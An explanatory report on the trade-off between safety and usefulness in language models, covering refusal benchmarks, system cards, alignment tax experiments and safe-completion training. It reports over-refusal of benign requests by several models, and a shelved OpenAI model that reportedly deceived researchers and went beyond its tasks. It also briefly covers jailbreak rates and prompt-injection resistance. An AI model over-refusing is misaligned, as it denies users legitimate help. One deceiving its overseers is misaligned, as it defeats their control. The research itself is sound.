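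A developer might reasonably want its model to refuse a request about a harmless human protein if the same method would work on a toxin. That could explain why Claude models are strict about protein design, but not why Opus 4.7 is so much stricter than Opus 4.6. Testing both models on biology with their safeguards off would show whether Opus 4.7 is more dangerous.

Caution only partly explains GPT-5.5's refusals, many of which look badly targeted. It was stricter about toxins and the most tightly controlled pathogens, refusing 88% of dual-use prompts. But it refused 58% of benign prompts and 52% of borderline ones, so it was no more careful with the pathogens in the borderline group than with ordinary human proteins. It also refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts but only 57% of requests to predict a structure. The reason to choose GPT-5.5 is its capability, since it beat Opus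 4.8 on six of nine benchmarks in a US government comparison.

### Successive system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's tests. Anthropic's cards usually compare a new model with earlier ones on the same prompts, which makes them a good source on changes between releases.

| Change of model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | safe responses rose from 97.27% to 98.76% | refusals rose from 0.05% to 0.08% |
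| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | safe responses fell from 99.27% to 97.84% | refusals fell from 0.71% to 0.06% |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, coding requests | refusals rose | refusals rose |

In each row, the newer model gained on one measure and lost on the other, so neither model dominates. The same pattern would appear if Anthropic had only moved the refusal threshold. But the rise in refusals of harmless requests from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is well within Anthropic's margin of error, so Opus 4.1 may have become safer without refusing more of them. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's coding results as mixed because the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

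Mythos Preview responded safely to harmful requests less often than Opus 4.6, and *Section 8*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, attributes almost all of the difference to requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of these and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Anthropic had just added this category to its tests. Without it, the two models would have been nearly equal on harmful requests, and Mythos Preview would have been close to dominating Opus 4.6.

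Anthropic's figures also show how narrow RefusalBench is. Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test but 33% of the harmless ones in RefusalBench. Similarly, GPT-5.5 refused far fewer harmless prompts in BioTIER than in RefusalBench. The best way to check whether a narrow test has produced a misleading result is to run a second test on the same subject, with prompts written by different people.

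### Google's Gemma models

The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models looks like the safest. The table gives SSP-Bench scores for four Gemma 3 models and one Gemma 4 model. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and higher scores are always better. The last column shows what share of attempts to extract personal information each model resisted.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered | Factual questions without a wrong answer | Personal information withheld |
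|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.8% | 96.3% | 46.4% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.4% | 99.6% | 74.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.4% | 99.6% | 82.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.5% | 99.7% | 85.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 98.0% | 89.1% | 45.3% |

The 1B model dominates the 27B model if a buyer looks only at harmful prompts and personal information. But the 27B model has far more knowledge and refuses fewer harmless prompts, so it isn't dominated when usefulness also counts. The difference in safety was barely visible on the older leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues used as a baseline, where the models scored 93.3% and 92.2%.

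The 27B model mainly has a more permissive threshold for refusing, and it doesn't seem to be worse than the 1B model at recognizing harmful prompts. The refusal rates can be used to estimate *d*′, which measures how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is about 3.3 for the 1B model and 3.8 for the 27B model, although the 27B figure depends on very few refusals of harmless prompts. In a separate set of attacks, Deniz and colleagues found that the 27B model often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. Better training could probably reduce this. The size of the fall in safety is uncertain because the paper gives a very different safety score for the 27B model in its comparison of judges.

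Gemma 4 31B did worse than the earlier Gemma 3 27B on both harmful and harmless prompts, so it looks dominated if only refusals are compared. But it gave fewer wrong answers, and its rate of withholding personal information was 20 percentage points higher, so Google improved one kind of safety while another got worse.

A lower price can justify releasing a model even if it scores worse on every quality measure. The 27B model beats the 12B model on three of the four measures, but the 12B model needs less than half as much memory at the same numerical precision. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Readers can easily check this explanation against published prices and response times.

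### Open weights and price in US government tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. An American model also matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

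DeepSeek therefore looked worse on capability, price and safety. CAISI's announcement is openly partisan, with the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", but presentation is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many users evidently cared about something the comparison left out. The most likely candidate is open weights, which let a company run a model on its own computers and adapt it, although one of the American models, gpt-oss, also has them.

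Price later became a better justification for releasing a model that looks dominated. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive depending on the task.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a clearer example of the value of open weights. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 on all nine capability benchmarks. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and never refused to help develop software exploits. GPT-5.5 was already available when GLM-5.2 came out, so GLM-5.2 wasn't overtaken by a later model.

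The open-weights explanation can be tested by comparing only open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the eight benchmarks they shared. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models and seemed harder to hijack with instructions hidden in an email or document. GLM-5.2 was therefore a reasonable choice among open-weight models. Open weights also add a safety risk that these scores don't measure, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

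The comparison unfairly favors the American models because CAISI turned off their outer safeguards for the capability tests and turned them on for the safety tests. The public can't buy a product that matches both results. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.5 might not beat GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which some security researchers do for legitimate reasons. CAISI's tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also measured the American models' capability with safeguards off.

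The way testers access a model may also explain why Kimi K2.6 appears less strict than GLM in one test and much stricter in another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, including Kimi K2.6. On RefusalBench, though, Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of dual-use prompts and the earlier GLM-5 refused only 9%. The two tests used different prompts and GLM versions, but they also accessed the models differently. CAISI ran downloaded weights, while RefusalBench used public online services. If a service's filter caused most of Kimi's refusals, the model would refuse far fewer prompts for someone who downloads it. Running the downloaded weights on RefusalBench's prompts would test this.

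### Rivals that come out later

A model can be on the frontier when it comes out and look dominated a few months later. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic presented Opus 5 as at least as good as Fable 5 on many practical tasks, faster, and half the price. Its safeguards are also slightly looser. Fable 5 is now a poor choice for many users, but Opus 5 wasn't available when Fable 5 came out.

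Something similar happened to GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks and that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development either.

An analyst can check this explanation by redrawing the frontier with only the models available on the release date. If the model was undominated then, releasing it was sensible, even if later models now dominate it. This explanation doesn't apply to Opus 4.7 on RefusalBench, because the models that dominate it include two of its predecessors.

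### Models that developers hold back

The public sees only the models that developers choose to release, and this selection can create or hide a trade-off. Suppose developers train nine models, one for each combination of a capability score of 1, 2 or 3 and a safety score of 1, 2 or 3, so that the two scores are uncorrelated. If developers release only the six models whose scores add up to at least 4, the correlation among the released models is −0.5. This apparent trade-off comes entirely from withholding the three models with the lowest combined scores.

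A minimum safety standard has the opposite effect. It makes the trade-off look weaker than it is, because developers never release the models that show it most clearly. Suppose the correlation among all trained models is −0.6 and developers hold back the less safe half. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation among released models will be only about −0.41.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is probably one of those missing models. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). In internal tests, it reportedly ignored instructions,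 tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

A study of released models would leave out OpenAI's unreleased successor to GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had released it, a plot might have shown that it was more capable and less safe than Astra, as the release claim predicts. One such model wouldn't establish a general trade-off, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether greater capability caused its failures.

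Delaying a release also gives rivals time to catch up, which benchmark plots don't show. Anthropic spent several months improving its safeguards before it released Fable 5 to the public. KrASIA reported that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks and stronger safeguards. GLM-5.2 came out about six months after GPT-5.2 and was about as capable, so if OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.2 by six months, it would have launched at about the same time as a similarly capable model that anyone can download.

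Developers can release a model sooner by accepting more refusals. Anthropic says it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and planned to reduce false alarms later. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. A model that refuses too much may be an early version of a better product, and its users get its other abilities months sooner. If the developer accepted the extra refusals for the sake of an earlier release, over-refusal should fall in later versions without a rise in harmful compliance.

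### When "dominated" is a fair verdict

"Dominated" is a fair verdict on a model, for a particular use, if all of these conditions hold:

1. Another model matches or beats it on every measure the buyer cares about and beats it on at least one. The buyer should choose the measures before seeing the scores, and include price, speed and open weights if they matter.
2. The better model was available at the time. For a purchase, that means today. For a judgment of the developer, it means the release date.
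3. Each model's scores all come from the version that the buyer would use, with the same safeguards on.
4. The gap is larger than sampling error and appears on a second test of the same subject.
5. The safety test was hard enough for the losing model to show an advantage if it had one.

Blaming poor engineering for a model that looks dominated requires more evidence, such as a later version that fixes the problem without getting worse, more expensive or more dangerous in other ways.

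Opus 4.7 meets the first three conditions for a protein designer who can still use Opus 4.6 and doesn't need better resistance to jailbreaks. It doesn't yet meet the fourth, because the evidence comes only from RefusalBench. It doesn't meet the fifth either, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 100%. The designer should still choose Opus 4.6, because the difference in benign refusals is so large. For a programmer, Opus 4.7 doesn't meet even the first condition.

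## What safety training costs a single model

Comparing one model before and after safety training shows how much capability the training caused it to lose. Both versions have the same developer and the same pretraining, which removes most of the differences found between released models. Those models differ in too many ways for a comparison across them to show how safety training affected any one of them.

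That cost is the alignment tax, the drop in a capability score between the two versions. *SAVeR²* (2026) writes the change as

Δ = *J*(after) − *J*(before),

where *J* is the model's performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax. This definition leaves open whether safety training has a cost. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, instead define the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which settles the question in advance.

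Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead without a control, because extra training on any narrow material can degrade abilities a model already had. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test, 64% after training on 1,000 safety examples, and 66% if trained instead on 1,000 harmless examples of similar length and style. Of the six-point drop after safety training, four points come from the extra training itself and only two from its safety content.

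Comparing a finished chat model with its base model mixes the effect of safety training with the effects of other post-training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. A better baseline is a version that had all the same training except the safety part.

Researchers without such a pair sometimes compare models built on the same base. Deniz and colleagues did this with models that had different post-training, and concluded that post-training affects the balance between safety and usefulness more than model size does. That is plausible, but the training methods differed in many ways besides safety, so the comparison can't show how safety training alone affected capability.

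### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a possible "tax" that would leave aligned models weaker than unaligned ones. They tested a very light intervention, a prompt of 14 sample conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On programming problems, small models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, but changing the test's formatting affected scores far more. None of the sample conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

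Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that reinforcement learning lowered the model's results on several standard tests when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Even so, people preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people. It then asked people to rank the model's own answers and trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers would get higher scores from the second.

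The remedy was to keep training on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. "With examples" means the prompt included solved questions.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
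| Reading comprehension (SQuAD), without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text removed the whole loss on SQuAD when the prompt included examples, but only about a seventh of the loss on DROP when it didn't. This difference suggests that part of the loss came from the format of the answers. SQuAD and DROP compare the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when its answers are correct. Examples in the prompt show the model the expected form, and with them most of the remaining loss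 on both tests disappears. The loss in translation is harder to explain this way, because about three points of it remain even with examples.

The remedy roughly doubled the training time of the reinforcement learning stage, but that stage still used less than 2% of the computing power needed to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, penalizing a small version of the model more heavily for drifting away from GPT-3, but even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the lost scores.

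InstructGPT is the classic example of an alignment tax, but its training had little to do with refusing harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and the finished model gave tips on shoplifting when asked. When they told it to be offensive, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The tax in the table is therefore the capability lost by training a model on people's preferences in general, and it doesn't show how much is lost by training a model to refuse.

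Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train for safety. In some conversations, Anthropic's crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply, because the researchers wanted to explore the model's weaknesses fully. The researchers then trained models of several sizes on both kinds of data and compared them with their base models on seven tests of knowledge and language.

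The training sharply lowered small models' scores. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher than their base models when the prompt had no examples and about the same when it did. The training also lowered small models' programming scores and raised larger ones', although the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues call the gains an "alignment bonus" and warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

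The bonus appears only when the prompt has no examples, so the training probably made the large models better at understanding what was being asked rather than more knowledgeable. It is also measured against base models, so a gain from the helpfulness data may have hidden a loss from the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the data suited the largest model best, because the crowdworkers had mostly talked to models with 52 billion parameters.

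Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained to judge replies using only the harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, and vice versa. Larger models performed better on a mixture of the two kinds of data. When they gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. An early version of the assistant refused too readily, which made it hard to provoke but not very helpful. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

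### Reasoning models

The strongest recent evidence of a tax comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They took three open-weight reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters and each built from the same Qwen chat model, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They did this separately with two datasets of 1,000 examples:

- **DirectRefusal** pairs each harmful request with a refusal. The model's "thinking" before the refusal is always the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!"
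- **SafeChain** also ends in refusals, but the thinking is long and different each time, and works through why the request is a problem.

Huang and colleagues trained the models for five passes over each dataset, then gave them 1,000 new harmful prompts and used an automatic moderation model to count harmful answers. Each table cell gives the model's accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, followed by its share of harmful answers.

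| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59%, 60.4% | 35.35%, 0.8% | 51.52%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56%, 50.7% | 40.40%, 6.3% | 54.55%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49%, 29.5% | 34.85%, 1.2% | 41.41%, 30.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered each model's GPQA score by 15 to 23 points. Huang and colleagues also report that s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Qwen model had scored before any reasoning training.

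SafeChain reduced capability less, but it was also less effective at preventing harmful answers. It halved s1.1-32B's harmful answers and lowered its average across three tests by 7.1 points. That average is less precise than it looks because one of the mathematics tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. The model solved three fewer of them, which accounts for almost half of the loss.

With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, a difference of two questions out of the 198 used here, which could easily be chance. Its share of harmful answers fell by 8.6 points, too much to be chance but much less than the 29.6 points for s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off still holds, since the model that lost the least capability also gained little safety. But LIMO-32B doesn't fit that conclusion, because with SafeChain it lost eight points on GPQA and its share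 of harmful answers didn't fall.

The accuracy a model loses for a given reduction in harm varies, and evidently depends on how well the training data suits the model. For every 10 points of harm reduction, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by 3.9 points for s1.1-32B, 3.4 for the DeepSeek model and 5.2 for LIMO-32B. With SafeChain, s1.1-32B lost 2.4 points and the DeepSeek model 1.2 for the same reduction, while LIMO-32B lost accuracy without any reduction in harm.

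Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the thinking in SafeChain's examples, which a larger DeepSeek model wrote, resembles what the smaller DeepSeek model would have written itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation with a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, but training on a version of the same data adapted to the model lowered it only to 48.7%. *Beyond SFT* (2025), which compared SafeChain with two other safety datasets, also found that the loss depended on the dataset.

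DirectRefusal probably does so much damage because it teaches the model to stop thinking. A reasoning model scores well by working through problems at length, and this dataset trains it on the same six-word thought 5,000 times. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from refusals of harmless science questions, which a multiple-choice test would mark as wrong. The two measures Huang and colleagues use can't distinguish a model that has become less capable from one that has started refusing more.

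There was also no control model, such as one trained on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short thinking. Without one, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the safety content and how much from the style of the data. The harm score is somewhat broad. The moderation model classed a Spanish translation of an English swear word as harmful, so part of the measured gain in safety may have little to do with serious harm.

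### Agents that train for safety and helpfulness in turn

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley, measures helpfulness instead of capability, so it isn't strictly a test of the alignment tax. But it compares many versions of the same models and, unlike the other experiments, covers agents.

The study uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say what the new dose should be. Another language model grades each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

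Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. Plaut then trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs, using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better output in each pair. Different runs targeted safety only, helpfulness only, one and then the other, or the average of the two. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half with a different grader.

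Before this training, the four models averaged about 1.3 for safety and 2.2 for helpfulness. Their developers had already given them safety training, but they still tended to act at the first opportunity. On the metformin task, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the additional safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

Plaut then tested whether later helpfulness training would undo the gain in safety. The share of the gain that persists is

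(*S*<sub>both</sub> − *S*<sub>helpful</sub>) / (*S*<sub>safe</sub> − *S*<sub>helpful</sub>),

where *S* is the safety score of a model trained for safety and then helpfulness, for helpfulness only, or for safety only. If those three scores were 2.2, 1.0 and 2.5, for example, 80% of the gain would have persisted. The actual average was 84%, and it ranged from 64% to 105% depending on the model and settings. In the opposite order, safety training erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. Only about 4% to 11% of it persisted, which is hardly distinguishable from zero.

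Earlier studies of chat models found that a little further training, even on harmless data, could weaken refusals. Plaut's result doesn't contradict them, because they measured whether models refuse harmful requests, while ToolEmu mostly measures the risks that agents take with legitimate ones. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports similar persistence, finding that models that learned safety before post-training kept most of it through later training on general data alone. In Plaut's study, however, the loss of helpfulness also persisted. Agents trained for safety and then helpfulness were much safer but less helpful than agents trained only for helpfulness.

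Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may not have worked well. The models already scored much higher for helpfulness than for safety, so they had less room to improve in helpfulness. Effective safety training combined with less effective helpfulness training would produce the same asymmetry.

Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across the training runs (R² = 0.77), but the two scores were almost unrelated across the attempts in the training data (R² = 0.01). GPT-5 mini averaged about 2.3 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness, better on both than the four models did before training, so the tasks don't require an agent to give up one for the other.

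Training for both goals at once didn't change the pattern, but this is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems, because few pairs had a large enough gap in the average of the two scores to be included. The combined runs had 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the grader, while the other runs had more than 10,000. The helpfulness score also rewards some recklessness. Qwen got 3 out of 3 for helpfulness when it guessed the metformin dose and 2 when it asked the user, though a doctor would probably have scored them the other way round.

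### From small experiments to released models

The losses that Huang and colleagues measured are probably larger than a competent developer would see. Their safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. It used only safety data, came after the reasoning training, and used the same settings for every model. A developer can mix safety examples with general ones, try many mixtures and keep the version that loses the least capability. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) calls training on safety data alone unrealistic for that reason, and treats a mixture with 15% safety data as closer to how developers train real products. Developers can also write safety data with the model they are training, which avoids the mismatch that seems to have hurt s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B.

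Model size also predicts the loss of capability, though less reliably. Small models lost more capability than large ones in the experiments by Askell and colleagues and Bai and colleagues. DirectRefusal also lowered accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 81.4% to 10.2% in the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 and from 91.6% to 48.8% in the 32-billion-parameter version. But large models can still lose capability when the training data is badly chosen. The larger s1.1 lost almost half of its score, even though its size is between those of the two models for which Bai and colleagues found no loss.

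Small experiments can also understate how much capability a model loses to safety training. Huang and colleagues and Plaut both used models that had already had some safety training, so their results show the capability lost by adding more, not the total loss. Developers also want models that resist determined attackers, and training for that may reduce capability more than training models to refuse plain requests. Three tests of science and mathematics would also miss a loss in writing, translation or long coding tasks.

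The trend is also hard to extend to the largest models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, need to reach a target, using one stand-in for a safety problem. Most leading open models now activate only part of their parameters at a time, so their sizes aren't comparable with those in the study. The study also didn't test whether each correction reduces capability, which researchers would need to know to predict the total loss. For the study's models with 3 billion parameters or more, testing rather than training took 45% to 71% of the computing time, and that excludes the work of finding the failures to correct.

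### What developers publish

A developer has every version of its model, so it could measure the alignment tax directly. The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers from 2022 came close to doing this by reporting scores for models of several sizes before and after training. Both companies had a commercial reason to report a low tax, but in the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues included the losses that their remedy failed to remove. They also explained that the size of the tax matters because developers may not adopt a safety method that makes their models less capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts a method's complexity as part of the tax, since a developer has to fit the method into an existing training process.

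Newer training methods make the safety tax harder to isolate. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Scores from before and after that stage would show the combined effect of all three. Training for them together may be good engineering, because the reasoning practice can repair damage from the safety data as it happens, but it leaves no version of the model that lacks only the safety training.

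Anthropic's system cards compare each new model with earlier ones, which also differ in capability training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training. Its cybersecurity tests come closer to isolating it because they compare the same model with and without safeguards. But those safeguards include filters that a developer can switch off, so the tests mostly measure lost usefulness rather than lost capability.

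A developer that wanted to publish the tax would need to train the model twice, once with the safety data and once with harmless examples of the same length in its place. It would then give both versions the same tests and count refusals separately from wrong answers. For a model that gets about half the questions right, detecting a one-point tax takes roughly 20,000 questions if the analyst compares only the two total scores. If the analyst compares the versions question by question, and they differ on 5% of the questions, about 2,000 are enough. GPQA, with 198 questions, is too small to detect a one-point tax by either method.

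## Methods that improve safety without an equal loss of usefulness

How much usefulness a model loses when it becomes safer depends partly on the developer's method. Some changes only trade one for the other. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, for example, the safety dataset that did less damage to reasoning also prevented fewer harmful answers. Better methods make a model safer without making it less useful, or more useful without making it less safe. Developers can achieve this by improving the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or by replacing refusals with safe answers that still help the user, but not by changing the refusal threshold.

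### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to guess the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this fails on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Their example is two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly blunter. OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second, although a full answer to either would be equally useful to an attacker.

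The wording of a dual-use request is poor evidence of who is asking, so a model that always complies will occasionally help an attacker, and refusing every such request would fail all the other users. A general explanation is often better than either, because it can help a student without giving an attacker the exact quantities and steps.

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for what its answer contains instead of how well it guesses the user's intent. The researchers first attach OpenAI's written policy on the topic to each request. A reasoning model writes out reasoning about the policy and an answer, and another model discards the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. Some of these answers are complete, some omit operational detail, and some are refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

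Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*), and the reward is

*h* × *s*.

An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. Some invented scores show how the formula works.

| Answer to a dual-use request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
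| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one slightly risky detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

OpenAI multiplies the two scores, so helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation. If the reward were their average, the fully detailed answer would earn 0.5. But helpfulness can outweigh a small risk. The bottom row shows that a slightly risky answer can earn more than a fully safe one. This may explain why, in OpenAI's controlled experiment, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

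### GPT-5, o3 and a controlled pair

OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in that respect. An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe. For 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers also rated the answers for safety and chose the more helpful answer in each pair.

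| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training → safe completion | Released models: o3 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts (AI grader) | higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts (AI grader) | about the same | 10 points higher |
| Answers that people rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Comparisons in which people found the answer more helpful | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

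The controlled pair is better evidence about the method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, and in that pair the main gain was in helpfulness. GPT-5's larger gain in safety may come partly from its other differences from o3, or stronger models may learn the method better, as Yuan and colleagues suggest.

The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

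The AI grader always gives a bare refusal a helpfulness score of 1, but a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3. Much of the improvement on malicious prompts, which was more than a full point in the controlled pair, could therefore come from more informative refusals. The gain on dual-use prompts was much smaller, though statistically significant.

The AI grader also rated helpfulness only for safe answers, so its scores leave out a loss to some legitimate users. When GPT-5 was asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, it withheld every number and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed pyrotechnician would have found o3's answer more useful, but OpenAI's policy classes such an answer as unsafe, so it would not count toward the helpfulness score. Human raters compared answers without this restriction and still preferred safe completion,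 which makes their comparisons the most convincing part of the study.

Safe completion hasn't eliminated over-refusal in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5, a later model, still refused many benign prompts in RefusalBench, although filters around the model may have caused some of those refusals.

### Reducing the alignment tax

Safe completion makes a model's responses to risky requests more useful. Other methods are meant to stop safety training from damaging abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

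*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests the idea that much of the capability loss from safety training comes from using examples written by a different model. The researchers have the model they are about to train rewrite the reasoning and answers in a safety dataset in its own words. They keep the original text if the new version is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it. They then train the model on the resulting dataset in the usual way.

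Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, leave the safety data alone and change the training steps. Each step shifts the model's parameters in a direction that improves safety, and some of that shift may harm other abilities. Sun and colleagues use about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers to estimate which directions matter for those abilities. They then remove the part of each safety step that lies along those directions:

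new step = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*),

where *g* is the original step and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent general ability. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a safety step of (3, 4) and a general-ability direction of (1, 0). The new step would be (0, 4), which still improves safety but no longer changes the parameter that matters for general ability.

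This protection is approximate. It holds only for small steps, and only for abilities that the examples represent. The important directions also shift during training, so Sun and colleagues recalculate them every 5 to 30 steps, depending on the training method.

*SAVeR²* combines a similar correction with reinforcement learning. It gives a reasoning model four safety rewards:

- for assessing in its reasoning whether the request is safe
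- for keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content
- for giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning
- for adding useful advice when it refuses

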